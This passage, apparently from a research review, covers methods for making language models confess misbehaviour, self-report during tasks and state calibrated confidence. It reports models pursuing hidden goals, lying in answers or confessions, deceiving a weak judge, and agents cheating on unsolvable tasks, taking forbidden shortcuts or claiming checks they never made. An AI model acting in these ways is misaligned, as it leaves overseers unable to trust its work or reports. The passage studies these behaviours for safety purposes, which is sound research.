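The trained model still pursued its hidden goals as successfully as before. It also became less obedient to the system prompt, following it over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the goal secret was in the system prompt, so some of the admissions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but wasn't the main cause. A goal learned in training might also be harder to elicit than one stated in the model's prompt.

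Both methods depend on someone asking for a report after the task. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak) instead trained agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to call a reporting tool while they were misbehaving. In unfamiliar environments, this reduced the rate of successful, undetected attacks more than monitors of similar capability did.

### Greater honesty or better reports

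Marks doubts that confession training has made models more honest. Li and colleagues' first variation suggests that such training helps only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. The original GPT-4.1 judged its own answers correctly 99% of the time, so there was almost nothing to correct. Training it to give false answers lowered that to 72%, so the admissions could have a larger effect.

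GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well before confession training, and its ordinary training tasks gave it no particular reason to lie in a confession. After Marks raised this point, the OpenAI researchers examined the model's failed confessions from before that training and found no deliberate omissions. So the training can't have removed lies from the confessions in those tests. Marks thinks it mainly made them more thorough.

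Barak and Wu agree that their tests provoked misconduct in the answer but not lies in the confession, and that greater thoroughness may explain the improvement. But they say honesty may also have improved, and they point to the weak-judge experiment, where the model had learned to deceive the judge in its answers without anyone training it to do so. Marks had also suggested that the model might have learned to satisfy the particular judge used in training, but dropped this explanation after Barak and Wu pointed out that the tests used a different judge prompt and unfamiliar tasks.

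More thorough reports are useful whatever the reason for the improvement. But if confession training improves only thoroughness, the results give little reason to trust a confession when the model could gain by lying in it. Marks proposes testing the method in cases where the model gives dishonest confessions before this training. Barak is more interested in training at a larger scale to see whether the method works.

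Research from Marks's own group raises doubts about whether a separate channel helps. In 2025, Wang and co-authors at Anthropic compared several ways to make models more honest. Training a model to report truthfully on itself in ordinary conversation raised its average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings. In three of these, researchers had first trained the model to lie.

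The Anthropic team also tried to create a channel, marked with special tags, reserved for honest statements. They gave it a distinctive writing style and trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers while answering the same questions honestly inside the tags. None of these attempts worked better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary answers and adding the tags afterwards, and the model repeated inside the tags the lies it told elsewhere. Marks still expects that a separate channel can work, while Barak sees OpenAI's results as evidence that it already does.

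Experiments on models trained to lie are also hard to interpret, because a model may come to believe the falsehood it learned to repeat, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that existing models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, and built 13 new ones with verified beliefs. The same doubt may apply to the three settings in the Anthropic study. It is weaker for Dietz and colleagues' model, because its reviews named the biases it had learned to exploit.

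Training can also change a model's score on an honesty test for reasons unrelated to honesty. In *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on guesses about an author's gender, with either true or false labels. They then tested the models on unrelated subjects, including 90 questions about topics that the Chinese state censors. Training on true labels changed the answers in the same way as training on false labels. Researchers who train on true reports therefore need to compare the results with training on false ones. Li and colleagues partly made this comparison in their second variation, where reversing the labels made a large difference.

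### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers can also reward a model for disclosing doubt within its answer. Damani and colleagues tested their scoring rule, which penalises misstated confidence, by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. Each question required combining facts from two paragraphs. The model was given both paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so it often had good reason to be unsure.

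Calibration error was measured by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and half are correct, its error is 0.40.

| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
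| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the scoring rule roughly halved the original error. In a separate experiment on maths, the calibration error was 0.10 with the scoring rule and 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

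A model that is right 62% of the time could achieve almost perfect calibration by always stating 62% confidence, even though this wouldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score, the average squared error, would be 0.235. The trained model's was 0.21, so its confidence was only moderately more informative than a constant. Its confidence also ranked answers only moderately well. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the trained model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. With the ordinary reward, this was 50%, no better than chance.

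Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were correct. It did nearly as well on the trained task, with a calibration error of 0.07, but it was less reliable on the other datasets, and the method required running two large models.

The grader counted an answer as correct only if its text matched an answer key exactly, so the model was learning to predict a match. The experiment doesn't show how well the rule works with a grader that accepts wrong answers.

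### Revealing the cheating or replacing it

Rewarding a model for confessing doesn't remove its incentive to cheat. In Hochberg's example, before the developers respond to the cheating, an agent gets a reward of 0.99 for overtly cheating on an unsolvable task and 0 for giving up. A reward for confessions changes neither amount, so the agent does best by cheating and then admitting it. Unlike the offenders Kaplow and Shavell describe, who still pay a fine when they come forward, a confessing model keeps all the reward it got by cheating.

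Rewarding an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible can make reporting a better option than cheating. In the same example, a reward of 1 for a correct report would exceed the 0.99 for cheating, and the user would receive an honest report instead of a false success.

Such a reward covers fewer kinds of misconduct than a confession can, because it does nothing about an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut on a task it could have solved properly, or one that finishes the work but claims a check it never made. The reward can also encourage false reports, as when Bottman and Oblomkov's models called correct functions buggy because the reward for finding bugs was too high. False confessions do less harm to the work itself, because they don't require the agent to abandon a task.

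Confessions are most useful when developers act on them, for instance by repairing a test that many models confess to gaming. Withholding the task reward when a model confesses to cheating would be riskier, because even if the confession kept its own separate reward, training would favour cheating that the model doesn't recognise or doesn't later admit, much as Hochberg's penalty favours cheating that a monitor misses.

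Developers could also combine the two methods. After rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, they could ask it to confess whether it had really tried. If the confession can't change the reward, the agent loses nothing by admitting that it gave up early. The developers could then check a random sample of confessions against the logs and, if the confessions prove reliable, use them to estimate how often they are rewarding agents for giving up.
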